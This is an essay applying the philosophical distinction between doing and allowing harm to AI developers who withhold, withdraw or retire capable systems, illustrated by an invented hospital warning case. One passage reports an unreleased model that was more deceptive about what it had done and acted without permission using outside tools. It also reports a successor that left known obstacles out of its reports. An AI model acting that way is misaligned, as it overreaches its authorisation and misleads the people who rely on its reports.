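# Withholding and withdrawing aid when AI developers restrict a capable system

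## What counts as withholding, withdrawing and restricting

AI developers sometimes restrict their systems by keeping a finished model off the market, blocking certain kinds of request, or retiring a model that people have come to use. They usually have a reason, such as a danger of misuse or a fault in the model. But some people the system would have helped then go without its help, and a few may come to serious harm. Moral philosophers and medical ethicists have long argued over a similar problem, the difference between withholding aid and withdrawing it. Their arguments bear on whether a developer that restricts its system does something close to harming those people, or only declines to help them.

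In an invented case, a hospital subscribes to an AI system that reads patients' records as staff update them. The system is hosted, meaning that it runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud provider, so the hospital can use it only while the service continues. It can detect early signs of a dangerous infection that doctors and nurses might miss, and warn them in time to treat it. In one version, the developer never enables the warning. In the other, the developer enables it, the wards work with it for a year, and then the developer switches it off. In both versions, a patient later develops the infection, nobody notices soon enough, and the patient dies. It seems natural to say that the developer in the first version failed to help. The second version feels worse to many people, as if the developer had helped cause the death, even though the patient dies of the same infection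 and the same warning is missing.

### Doing harm and allowing harm

Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the philosophical debate, opens with two mountain rescue cases. In the first, a rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital and passes a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If the worker stops to free Charlie, the other two will die. Most people think the worker may drive on. In the second case, the boulder is blocking the road, and the worker can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it towards Charlie, who would otherwise survive. Pushing the boulder seems wrong, even though the choice is still between two lives and one. The doctrine of doing and allowing explains this difference by holding that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

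Someone does harm, in this sense, when they are the agent of the harm, like the worker who crushes Charlie with the boulder. Someone allows harm when they fail to prevent it, or let it proceed, and its source is independent of their own conduct. Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, explained the contrast by looking at the sequence of events that ends in the harm. Someone does harm by starting the sequence or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. Someone allows harm by refraining from stopping a sequence they could stop. Foot also classed removing an obstacle that was holding the sequence back as allowing harm. A barrier is anything that holds back a harm in this way, such as a safety net, a ventilator or a working alert system. The developer that switches off the hospital's warning removes a barrier, and philosophers disagree about barriers more than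 about almost anything else in this area.

A danger can be "independent" of the agent even if it was not there when the agent acted. Warren Quinn imagined a man who regularly refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends without refuelling it, and the neighbour dies. Quinn thought it odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before the man left, but the man plainly let him die and did not kill him. Woollard replies that the order of events does not matter. In the hospital case, too, the patient may catch the infection months after the developer switched the warning off, and that delay does not by itself mean that the developer killed the patient. Independence also cannot mean that the agent made no difference, since the neighbour would usually have lived had the man behaved otherwise. Woollard concedes that Foot never said what the right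 kind of independence is, and that her account is incomplete until someone does.

Asking whether the patient would still have died if the developer had never existed is not a reliable way round this difficulty. With no developer there would have been no warning, so the answer appears to be yes, and the test classes both versions of the hospital case as allowing. But the test can err in both directions. An assassin who shoots a man has killed him even if a second assassin would otherwise have done so. In an example of Shelly Kagan's, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and starves when his elder brother, now king, refuses him food. The elder brother only allows the death, but if he had never existed, the younger would have had the throne and plenty to eat. Similarly, if this developer had never existed, the hospital might have bought a rival's product with the warning switched on.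 The test would then imply that the developer did harm merely by never enabling a feature, which is hard to believe.

### Why the contrast between act and omission is not enough

Much of the vocabulary comes from a pair of medical cases. A doctor who does not connect a patient to a ventilator withholds aid, because she does not start giving help that she could give. A doctor who disconnects a patient from a ventilator withdraws aid, because she ends help that the patient is already receiving. Disconnecting requires a physical movement and not connecting does not, so one might think that the doctor who withdraws aid kills the patient, while the doctor who withholds it lets the patient die. Quinn's theory suggests this too, since an agent does harm, on his account, if the part of her conduct that most directly explains the harm is something she did, and allows harm if it is something she left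 undone. Quinn said that cases of active withdrawal might require amendments to the theory, but as Woollard notes, he never explained them.

Many people describe a doctor who switches off a ventilator, with proper authority, as letting the patient die. The philosopher Jeff McMahan compares this doctor with an enemy of the patient who sneaks into the hospital and turns off the same kind of machine. Both flip a switch and both patients die from lack of air, but McMahan judges that the enemy kills and the doctor allows the death. One could object that the enemy's malice is influencing this judgement, so Woollard constructs a version in which the motive stays the same. If she is right that the contrast remains, the physical movement cannot be what distinguishes killing from letting die.

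The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not always match the distinction between action and inaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* repeats Foot's remark that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled, which would be doing by inaction. Its example of allowing by action is a benefactor who calls an attorney to cancel the regular payment that was keeping a starving child alive. The entry adds that philosophers dispute how to classify both cases. Woollard proposes keeping the two distinctions separate. Withdrawing aid is an action, which explains why people are tempted to call it doing harm, but it can still count as allowing harm.

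Software gives a further reason to distrust the contrast between act and omission. The developer could build the hospital's warning to run until an engineer turns it off, or to lapse at the end of each month unless an engineer renews it. Ending the service takes an act under the first design and an omission under the second, but the wards lose the same protection on the same day. It would be strange if the default setting determined whether the company had done harm.

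### The difference between an ability and aid

An ability is something a system can do when someone runs it and permits it to, whereas aid is help that reaches somebody. The hospital's system may have been able to detect the infection from the day it was installed, but while the warning was off, no nurse got an alert and no patient was safer. A developer that removes the ability at that stage has withdrawn no aid from anyone in the hospital, though it may still have withheld aid, perhaps wrongly.

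A developer takes an ability away only if somebody was already using it, and whether the system has been released doesn't settle that. A released system can have abilities that no customer has ever found a use for, and engineers testing an unreleased system may already be using it for useful work. This is easy to miss because people speak of "taking away" an ability as though somebody must have been using it.

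Aid also doesn't have to be visible. On most days the warning system would raise no alarm, but it would still protect the patients, as a net protects an acrobat who never falls. So a developer that removes the system from a ward where the alarm never went off may still be withdrawing aid.

It is harder to say who was receiving the help. The nurses had received it for a year, and the patients on the wards were receiving it on the day the warning stopped. But the system never monitored a patient admitted a month later. The developer has withdrawn aid from the nurses, but has arguably only withheld it from this patient. The question hardly arises with a ventilator, which serves one known patient at a time. A hosted system serves an institution whose patients come and go, and the person who dies may well have arrived after the help ended. Anyone who calls the shutdown a withdrawal from that patient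 needs to explain why the hospital's standing protection was already partly hers.

### Five kinds of restriction

A restriction is any step by which a developer makes an ability of its system unavailable, in part or whole, to some users or all. Restrictions differ in how likely it is that somebody was already receiving help:

- The developer builds a system and never releases it. The hospital hears of a product that can spot the infection, and the product does not come out.
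- The developer releases the system with an ability blocked. The hospital gets the software, and the infection warning is off from the start.
- The developer blocks an ability after release. The warning works for a year and then stops, while the rest of the system carries on.
- The developer retires or suspends the system as a whole. OpenAI's retirement of its model GPT-4o belongs here, as does the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from its rival Anthropic.
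- The system stops in the middle of a task on which someone's safety depends. A nurse has left the system to follow one patient's readings overnight while she attends to an emergency elsewhere, and the developer cuts the service at two in the morning.

The overnight case differs from an ordinary shutdown because people have planned the next few hours around the system and have no time to change those plans. The closest medical comparison is a surgeon who walks out during an operation. With a month's notice, the hospital using the system could put a nurse back at the bedside.

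OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a system built and never released. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, the version then in use, and handled complex jobs on its own. But OpenAI's researchers found that it was more deceptive than the earlier model, including about what it had or had not done, and that it tended to continue without the user's permission, sometimes with outside tools when using them could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work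 (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, though it hoped to reuse the base model in later versions of GPT-6. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra ended nobody's aid, because no customer had come to depend on it and those using GPT-6 Astra kept it. For those weeks, customers went without a model that was better at some things and less honest about its own work. If somebody came to harm in that time whom that model would have saved, OpenAI withheld aid from that person rather than withdrawing it.

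In other cases, a single mechanism can produce more than one kind of restriction. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a refusal boundary, the line beyond which the model turns a request down, that can become stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A security engineer at a hospital, for example, might use the model to find weaknesses in the hospital's network. If OpenAI flags her on her first day, she never gets the model's help with the requests it refuses under the stricter boundary. If OpenAI flags her after six months, she loses help that the hospital's defences may by then depend on. The setting is the same in both cases, so whether the company has withheld aid or withdrawn it depends only on her history with the model.

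### Classifying a restriction and justifying it

Classifying a developer's restriction does not settle whether it is justified. Parents who do not feed their children may count as merely letting them die, but their conduct is appalling. Someone who kills in self-defence does harm and may be entirely in the right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if killing were by definition worse than letting die, the question of whether it is worse would have only a trivial answer. The entry also separates the classification from the agent's intention and from how easily the agent could have prevented the harm. A developer that could have kept the hospital's warning running with little effort is more open to blame than one that would have been ruined by doing so, but this difference does not affect whether the developer did harm or allowed it.

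So withholding can be wrong, for example if the developer has tested the warning, knows it works, and leaves it off to punish the hospital for a critical review. Withdrawing the warning can be justified if, after a year, it has begun to miss infections and the nurses, who have learned to trust it, no longer look for the signs themselves. Switching it off and telling them why may then be the developer's safest option.

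The classification matters because it may affect how strong the developer's reason has to be. Quinn understood the doctrine as a claim about what it takes to justify an act, not about how bad the act is when it is unjustified. He gave the example of privacy in the home. A person's right to keep the police out is easier to override than the right to keep other citizens out, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, if removing a warning counts as doing harm, a developer may need a stronger reason to remove one than to withhold one. A developer who withholds a warning without good reason may still deserve severe blame.

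GPT-6.1 Astra is easy to classify, but whether OpenAI was right to shelve it depends on how serious its faults were, what was lost through the delay, and what standard the company applied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's own safety report on the replacement, which performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. One of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra back was similar. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether the model OpenAI released reported its work more fully than the one it shelved.

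## The view that ending one's own aid lets harm happen

If a hospital accuses a developer of killing a patient by switching off its warning system, the developer can reply that the infection killed her and the company only stopped protecting her from it. In the best version of this reply, which draws on Foot and McMahan, most restrictions of an AI system count as allowing harm. Some do not, depending largely on what the system still needs from the developer to keep working.

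### Foot's four relations to a harmful sequence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot distinguishes four ways an agent can relate to a harmful sequence of events. Starting or sustaining the sequence counts as doing harm. Enabling it by removing a barrier, or forbearing to prevent it, counts as allowing harm.

Both versions of the hospital case then count as allowing harm. The developer that never turns the warning on forbears to prevent the infection from running its course, and the developer that turns it off after a year enables the infection, in Foot's sense of the word. No one at the company infected the patient or made the infection worse in either version.

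Foot connected this classification to negative rights, which are rights against interference, and positive rights, which are rights to aid or support. She thought that interfering with someone generally takes more justification than withholding goods and services. She took interference to mean breaking into an existing sequence and starting a new one, so anyone who violates a negative right must be doing harm. If Foot is correct, the patient has a strong claim that the developer not make her ill, while any claim she has to the developer's continued help is a positive right and usually weaker.

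But if removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm, too many acts become cases of allowing. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier, and nobody thinks that a gunman merely lets his victim die. An executioner who opens the trapdoor of a gallows also removes what was holding the prisoner up. Samuel Rickless, who defends the uniform treatment of barriers, answers that nothing was threatening the prisoner's life before the trapdoor opened, so the executioner starts a new sequence. That may be right about the gallows, but it doesn't help with a stranger who removes the one thing protecting somebody from an existing danger.

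### The enemy and the firefighter

McMahan devised pairs of cases to show that removing a barrier to harm sometimes counts as doing harm and sometimes as allowing it. In one pair, a person leaps from a burning building and a firefighter sets up a self-standing net underneath. In the first version, the person's enemy takes the net away while the firefighter's back is turned. In the second, the firefighter moves it to another building, where two more people are about to fall. McMahan judges that the enemy kills the person who jumped, while the firefighter allows the death. He draws the same contrast between an enemy and a doctor who each switch off a ventilator.

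Rickless suspects that the enemy's malice is misleading us. He thinks that a passer-by with no grudge who moved the net from beneath one person to save five would also be allowing harm. Woollard's version of the case, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, answers this suspicion fairly well, because the person who moves the net has the same good motive throughout. A private citizen moves a net from beneath the person who jumped because he needs it to save his wife, Violet, from another fire nearby. Woollard thinks that if he owns the net, he merely allows the death and may do so, but if the person who jumped owns it, he does harm and acts wrongly. Her example changes the contrast slightly, because McMahan's firefighter and enemy differ in who set up the net, whereas her two cases differ in who owns it. She builds her own account on ownership.

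The AI counterpart to the enemy is someone who breaks into the developer's computers and shuts off the hospital's warning because he wants a particular patient dead. If she dies of an infection the nurses would otherwise have caught, most people would say he killed her. A developer that shuts off the same warning leaves the ward in the same condition, so its defence must rest on a real difference between itself and the intruder.

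### McMahan's conditions

McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), tried to find that difference. His account covers only the removal of life-supporting aid or protection, not killing in general. He first considers who provided the aid or protection. He proposes that a person who removes what someone else provided does harm, unless he is acting on the provider's behalf. If he provided it himself, he may only be allowing harm, depending on two further facts.

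One factor is whether the aid was already operative. McMahan discusses Kagan's example of a donor who posts a cheque that would save a life, then intercepts it and tears it up. The donor needed to do nothing more for the cheque to arrive. But it had not yet protected anybody, and McMahan thinks the donor lets the person die.

If the aid was already operative, the remaining question is whether it was complete and self-sustaining or still needed something from the person who gave it. McMahan illustrates the second kind with the story of a little Dutch boy, which Bronner (2018) quotes in full in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*. The boy sees a dike beginning to crack and puts his finger in the hole. He waits many hours for someone who can help, but nobody comes. Bored and hungry, he takes his finger out and leaves. The dike bursts within minutes, and the flood kills many of the townspeople. The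 boy was holding back the water, and he acted when he pulled his finger out, but the town was protected only as long as he kept his finger there. McMahan concludes that he allows the flood.

In the contrasting case, which Lange retells in *On Fetal Rights*, someone notices a crack in a pipe that threatens to spill poison into another person's water supply, and repairs it. They later remove the repair, and the other person dies of poisoning. Here too, the same person provides the protection and takes it away, but the repair would have kept the water clean without any further effort from them. McMahan counts this as killing.

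On his account, a person who removes a barrier allows harm only if they provided the barrier and it was either not yet operative or not self-sustaining. In one statement of the view he added that the person must not have caused the need for aid, but he later treated this as a separate matter. If I infect you, keep you alive with a machine and then disconnect it, I still let you die by disconnecting it, but doing so turns my earlier act of infecting you into a killing.

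McMahan also accepts that people can act for one another or as a team, so a second firefighter may move the first one's net. An engineer who switches off the hospital's warning on her employer's instructions is in the same position as the employer. A government that orders a developer to suspend a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5, is harder to classify.

### Hosted and locally run systems

When the hospital's system is hosted, the developer or its cloud provider has to supply computing each time the software checks a patient's record. Engineers may not need to do anything for months, but the service still occupies machines that could be used for other work. In his later book, *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan holds that aid is not self-sustaining if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider", even if it runs without further action (quoted in Persson and Savulescu, 2005,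 *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*). He had in mind life-support machines that draw on a provider's resources and keep them from other uses. A hosted warning is very similar, with server time in place of the boy's finger. If McMahan is right, a developer that ends the warning allows whatever harm follows.

An advantage of this view is that the default setting doesn't matter, because the warning uses the developer's machines whether ending it requires acting or not acting.

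The hospital's subscription to those machines strengthens its claim, and a developer that breaks the contract may be seriously at fault, but the developer still lets harm happen rather than causing it. Similarly, a lifeguard who abandons his post lets swimmers drown, even though the beach was paying him to stay. His contract explains why his conduct is so bad, but it doesn't make leaving his post the same act as holding the swimmers under the water.

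Now suppose that the developer sells the hospital a copy of the model, which runs on a computer in the hospital's basement. The nurses would keep getting their alerts even if the developer went out of business. Then the developer sends a command over the internet that disables the copy. The developer provided this protection, but the protection no longer needed anything from it, so the command looks like removing the repair from the pipe. On McMahan's account this would be doing harm, although the model, the patients and the missing alert are the same as before. The computer's location matters on this account, odd as that may seem, because the developer could have protected the patients in this case by leaving the hospital alone, which would not have protected them in the first case.

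The comparison with the pipe is imperfect. The repair is holding back poison when someone removes it, whereas on many days the warning system is only standing ready because nobody on the ward has the infection. The firefighter's net was also standing ready, and McMahan lets him move it. Since the net stands up by itself, his verdict seems to depend either on its not having caught anyone yet or on its being needed elsewhere. On the first reading, a developer that disables the local copy on a day without infections removes aid that isn't yet operative, and so only allows a later death. The second reading doesn't excuse the developer, because the copy in the basement is no use to anyone else. A local model that adjusts a patient's ventilator minute by minute would be more like the repaired pipe, and disabling it remotely would be doing harm on either reading.

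The developer might also build the local copy so that it stops unless it receives a renewal code every month. Withholding the code then looks like allowing harm, because the copy needs something from the developer. This seems too easy, since any company could make its future shutdowns easier to defend by adding a code. A better test may be whether the developer's contribution does anything to protect patients. Server time and updates that keep the warning accurate when the hospital changes the format of its records both do, so a developer that merely stops sending such updates allows the warning to become less accurate. The renewal code only lifts a block that the developer installed. McMahan's conditions don't clearly separate these contributions, so the distinction may depend partly on what people expect of software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard argued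 in 2023 that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

### What the patient loses

McMahan's conditions classify the cases but don't explain why the classification matters. Frances Kamm argues that when an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life he would have had through the agent's help at that time, and the alternative is to impose on the agent. In her view, these features matter because a person has a stronger claim against an agent to what he has independently of that agent's current efforts than to what he would have only through them.

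This view is perhaps the most attractive part of the developer's case. When the developer ends a hosted warning and a patient dies of a missed infection, she loses years that she would have had only through the developer's service. An intruder who shuts off the same warning takes something that she had without his help. So the developer and the intruder can owe her different things even if they flip the same switch with the same result.

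Kamm's second feature also applies to a hosted system, because keeping the warning on requires the company to go on supplying it. The burden may be trivial for one hospital. It is heavier if the developer has found that the same model helps criminals break into hospital networks, and can keep the wards protected only by continuing to run the model for the criminals too.

But ending aid sometimes takes more from people than the aid gave them. Persson and Savulescu imagine a dying patient who is receiving a drug from a machine. His body is so adapted to the drug that stopping it would kill him by shock before his disease could. The doctors discover that the drug is not prolonging his life, and that he will permanently lose consciousness within minutes whether they stop it or not. Persson and Savulescu say that if the doctors switch off the machine, they cause his death in a new way, through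 shock, and they take Kamm's analysis to imply the same. Kamm concedes that this killing would have practically the same moral weight as letting him die by ending the aid.

That concession is easy to understand when the patient had only minutes left. A hospital ward can resemble that patient in a more troubling way if the nurses have stopped looking for signs of infection because the software does it. If a nurse would have noticed a patient's fever before the warning was installed, but nobody notices it after the warning is switched off, the patient loses more than the developer's help had given her. Kamm's first feature is then missing, and the developer's claim that it only took back its own help is at its weakest.

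### The objection that withdrawal causes death

English law has accepted that a doctor who withdraws life support can be letting the patient die. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the Law Lords, then the country's highest judges, authorised the removal of the feeding tube that was keeping Tony Bland alive in a persistent vegetative state, and they treated this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu disagree. They think the staff would have been letting him die if they had not replaced the last bag of nutrition when it ran out, but that removing the tube changed his situation in a way that led to his death. They argue that the judges would have had to explain how this differed from active euthanasia and murder if they had admitted it.

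Their argument depends on a general account of letting something happen. Roughly, you let an event occur if it will occur unless you intervene, you know you could intervene, and you decide not to. The test is what would have happened if you had made no decision at all. A mother who decides not to feed her baby lets it die, because the baby would also have starved if she had been unconscious. But if the doctors had made no decision about Bland's tube, it would have stayed in, keeping him alive.

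McMahan agrees about the mother. He thinks what she did was so wrong that people call it killing her baby, and he warns against letting moral judgements affect the classification. Persson and Savulescu accuse him of the same mistake in reverse. He counts aid as unfinished when it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, and they take "properly belong" to mean that the provider may rightfully use them. So they suspect that he calls these withdrawals letting die because he already thinks them permissible. If we called a developer's restriction allowing harm only because it seemed justified, the developer could hardly argue that the restriction is easier to justify because it only allows harm.

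Some experiments support the suspicion, at least about people in general. In work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, Cushman and colleagues (2008) found that moral appraisals affect whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing, and Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result for decisions at the end of life. McMahan's method relies heavily on such judgements about cases. The same influence could also work against a developer. Someone who finds a shutdown callous may, for that reason alone, say that the company killed the patient.

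However, the charge of circularity is overstated. We can usually establish who owns a server without first deciding whether its owner may switch it off. On McMahan's account, an owner can act very badly by withdrawing his own resources and still be letting someone die rather than killing them. So McMahan's distinction is less purely factual than he wanted, since it relies on facts about property, but it doesn't assume that withdrawing one's own aid is always permissible.

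Persson and Savulescu's test also has an awkward result for software. Under the test, ending the hosted warning causes the patient's death if the warning runs until an engineer turns it off, but lets her die if it lapses each month unless someone renews it. They could accept this result because they think the distinction has no moral importance. They find it absurd that someone could be permitted never to supply aid yet forbidden to withdraw it. They also don't say that the person who withdraws aid has killed anyone, since in the ordinary case the disease kills the patient. Their view therefore gives little support to a hospital that wants to accuse the developer of something close to murder.

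Critics of this view also have a more logical objection. Someone who leaves his aid in place lets the other person live, they argue, so removing it cannot be letting that person die. They think the alternative to letting something happen must be an act that would prevent it. This seems less persuasive when the aid needs continued contributions. The Dutch boy who stands for hours with his finger in the dike is keeping the town dry, not letting it stay dry. A developer that runs a hosted warning is likewise keeping patients safe, so when it stops, it does not interrupt something that was going on without it.

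Persson and Savulescu's aquarium example is harder to answer. McMahan accepts that a man who takes fish he has bred out of his own aquarium, where he had been supplying the water, lets them die. Persson and Savulescu then suppose that one fish from the sea has got into the tank. If the owner removes them all, McMahan seems committed to saying that he kills the sea fish and lets the others die. It is hard to believe that a fish's origin could matter so much. A defender of McMahan could perhaps reply that the owner is supplying the sea fish's water too, but it was already strange to say that he lets the fish he bred die rather than kills them.

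### Two senses of causing death

Bronner thinks that critics such as Persson and Savulescu attack a claim that nobody needs to make. In a broad sense, an act causes a death if the death would not have occurred without it. Switching off a ventilator causes death in this sense, and if a relative asks the doctor whether it would kill the patient, she can truthfully say yes. In a narrower sense, someone causes a death only if their part in it counts as doing harm. Bronner argues that the rule against doctors killing patients uses the narrower sense. A doctor's order not to resuscitate a patient may determine whether the patient lives, but even the critics don't say that she breaks the rule by writing it.

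Bronner adds the case of a doctor who stops a shooting victim's bleeding by putting her fingers into the bullet holes. The victim, who is competent to decide, demands that she stop touching him. She takes her fingers out and he dies. He would have lived if she had kept them in place, but Bronner thinks she clearly did not kill him in the sense that the rule forbids. The developer can similarly accept that the patient would have lived if the warning had stayed on, but deny that this is enough to show that the developer harmed her.

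The distinction between the two senses does not by itself show that the developer allows harm rather than causing it. To show this, Bronner argues that aiding someone means preventing harm from reaching them, so withdrawing the aid means no longer preventing that harm and allowing something else to cause it. For example, turning off a stove lets the water in a pot cool, whereas adding ice makes it cool.

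This also lets Bronner answer an objection about an interloper, a stranger much like McMahan's enemy at the ventilator. The philosopher Dan Brock raised it against the standard medical view, and Franklin Miller and Robert Truog later took it up. They ask how the stranger can cause the patient's death by turning off the machine if a doctor who turns it off does not. Bronner replies that the doctor stops providing treatment, while the interloper prevents someone else from providing it. The developer and the intruder in its computers differ in the same way.

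Bronner's doctor, however, is acting at the patient's request, and no hospital asked its developer to stop the warning. Bronner considers two ways to describe a doctor who withdraws treatment without consent. She might be wrongfully letting the patient die, or she might have become an interloper herself, obstructing colleagues who are still trying to treat the patient. The second description would not apply if she were the only person giving treatment and owned the equipment. A developer running its own model on its own machines looks much like that doctor. The lack of consent makes its decision harder to justify, but it is still withdrawing its own aid.

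The nurses complicate this. They act on the alerts, they are treating the patient too, and they want to continue. Bronner admits a related difficulty in medicine, where a doctor often withdraws treatment that other staff began and have been adjusting. The doctor seems to be preventing them from continuing it. To avoid calling her an interloper, Bronner has to assume that she acts as a member of the team that gives the treatment, and he isn't sure that this is correct. It would be harder to justify treating a software company and the nurses on a night shift as one team.

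A lifeguard who hauls a drowning swimmer to shore and then throws him back does more than stop preventing his death. Bronner assumes that withdrawing treatment is less like this than like taking away a hand that was holding the swimmer's head above water, but he calls this debatable and notes that McMahan was ambivalent. Of the two software cases, ending a hosted service is closer to taking away the hand, and disabling the copy in the basement is closer to throwing the swimmer back.

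Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat the removal of a barrier as a third kind of conduct, between doing and merely allowing harm. They think people can be expected to sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid removing a barrier, and more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm. If they are right, the developer that switches off a working warning needs a better reason than the one that never turned it on, though not as good as it would need for infecting the patient. That fits the common feeling that the second version of the hospital case is worse without being murder. But accepting their view also means giving up part of the developer's defence, which was that ending its own aid is no different in kind from not giving it.

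McMahan was unsure how much it matters whether an act counts as doing harm or allowing it. In a passage from his 1993 article, quoted in the online collection *doing and allowing*, he imagines choosing between killing one person to save two and allowing the two to die. He finds it hard to believe that how one acts on a single occasion could matter more than the entire additional life that would be lost. A developer might face such a choice over the copy in the basement if disabling it would lead to one patient's death and leaving it running would let an attacker use it to kill two people. McMahan's conditions may imply that sending the command to disable it counts as doing harm, but his doubt gives the developer some reason to send it anyway.

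## The view that some restrictions take away protection that belongs to others

A developer that restricts an AI system may sometimes do harm by taking away protection that has come to belong to the people it protects, even though the developer built the system. Suppose a company sells a car, and the buyer is later trapped on a hillside with the car between him and a rolling boulder. If an employee of the company drives the car away, the company can't defend itself by pointing out that it built the car, because the buyer owns it.

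### Quinn's account of action

Quinn's theory leads to a similar conclusion no matter who owns the system, because its only test is whether someone's most direct contribution to a harm was an action. Suppose an engineer is so busy with another product that she never enables the hospital's warning. Her work on that product contributes to a patient's death only in that it explains why she didn't enable the warning. Her most direct contribution is therefore her failure to enable it, so she allows the death. If she instead switches off a warning that was already running, her most direct contribution is an action. Under Quinn's theory she does harm, whether the software runs on the developer's machines or the hospital's.

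The difficulty is that every active removal of a barrier then counts as doing harm. In one of McMahan's cases, a man will be disfigured unless he has an expensive operation within a week. He seizes a wealthy stranger's wallet, which contains enough cash for the operation, and the stranger chases him and takes the wallet back. The stranger acts, but few people would say he disfigured the man. Quinn thought his theory needed amendments, which he never spelled out, and this may be the sort of case he had in mind.

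*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* points out that Quinn also left the contrast between action and inaction largely unexplained. With software, the difference isn't always obvious. If a developer blocks one kind of request, a filter may intercept the nurse's question and return a refusal, which could be described as something the software does or as its failure to answer.

Quinn added a refinement that bears on automatic shutdowns. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a train passenger sees somebody tied to the tracks ahead. He could stop the train but lets it run on because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, even without moving, because the train acts as his agent. A licence that shuts down the hospital's warning unless an engineer renews it is a little like the train. If the developer lets the licence expire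 because it wants the warning to end, Quinn could perhaps treat the expiry as the developer's own action. His theory would then depend less on the software's default setting, but it would still give the wrong answer about the wallet.

Quinn's explanation of why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it has probably lasted better than his way of telling the two apart. He considers someone trapped on a road whom others could kill to prevent a greater loss to themselves. Quinn argues that if they were entitled to kill him whenever they would gain more than he would lose, his body would belong to the community and not to him. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't show why the line should fall between doing and allowing. A morality could also give people some say over their bodies by protecting the upper half more strictly than the lower half. That would be arbitrary, but she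 doesn't see what in Quinn's argument rules it out.

### How a missing barrier becomes part of a harm

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill the gap in Quinn's argument. She imagines that a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die without immediate hospital treatment. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, but a parked car is in its way. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder hits Victor. Woollard thinks that Bob merely allows the harm if the car is his, but does harm if it is Victor's. She thinks ownership matters in the same way for the net that a man moves to save his wife.

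Woollard's explanation begins with Foot's idea that a sequence of events leads to a harm. Some of the facts on which the harm depends are part of this sequence, and others are background conditions. When a boulder rolls down a hill and crushes someone, its rolling is part of the sequence, while the absence of a wall that would have stopped it is a background condition. She holds that an agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if all the relevant facts about his behaviour are background conditions.

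She calls a fact substantial if it is by nature suited to be part of such a sequence. Most of her examples are positive facts, such as the fact that a boulder is rolling. Negative facts, such as the fact that there is no wall, are normally non-substantial.

When Bob drives off in his own car, his driving matters to Victor's death only because it leaves no car in the boulder's path. If the boulder had been too big for a car to stop, driving off would have made no difference. Woollard concludes that when someone's behaviour contributes to a harm only through a background condition, the behaviour is a background condition too. On this view, Bob does not do harm by taking his own car, even though it is a positive fact that he drove off.

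By this reasoning alone, Bob would also merely allow harm when he takes Victor's car. Woollard therefore adds that the absence of a barrier becomes part of the harmful sequence if the barrier belongs to the victim. She calls such a fact "relatively substantial" because it counts as part of the sequence only for a particular outcome. The absence of Victor's car was part of the sequence that killed him, but if plants later grow where the car used to block the sun, its absence is just a condition of their growth. Removing a man's parachute before he jumps is also doing harm, because the parachute belongs to him.

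Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, argues that ownership changes the role of an absence because the default is for other people to leave our property alone while we are using it. Victor's protection belonged to him and would have kept working if Bob had not interfered.

The patients in the hospital don't own its software, so they aren't quite in Victor's position, but Woollard's book *Doing and Allowing Harm* extends the account to cover them. According to Blair's (2015) summary in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, the absence of a barrier is also relatively substantial if the barrier belongs to a third party who has legitimately authorised its use to protect the victim. If the hospital buys the copy in its basement and uses it to watch over the wards, a developer that disables the copy does harm to the patient who then dies, even though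 the developer wrote the software. If the hospital's own managers switched off the copy, they would probably be allowing the death, even if they had badly failed in their duty to the patient.

McMahan could reach the same verdict, since the copy in the basement needs nothing more from the developer. The two accounts differ more clearly over protection that continues without further help but still belongs to the person who provides it. Woollard imagines that the interest on someone's savings goes to a poor village each month. The villagers have fed themselves with it for over a year, and the owner doesn't need to do anything to keep the payments going. On McMahan's original conditions, stopping the payments looks like doing harm, because the aid is operative and self-sustaining. Woollard thinks an owner who stops them merely allows harm, as long as the money is his. On her account, a developer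 also merely allows harm if it lends a hospital a computer with the model on it and later takes the computer back.

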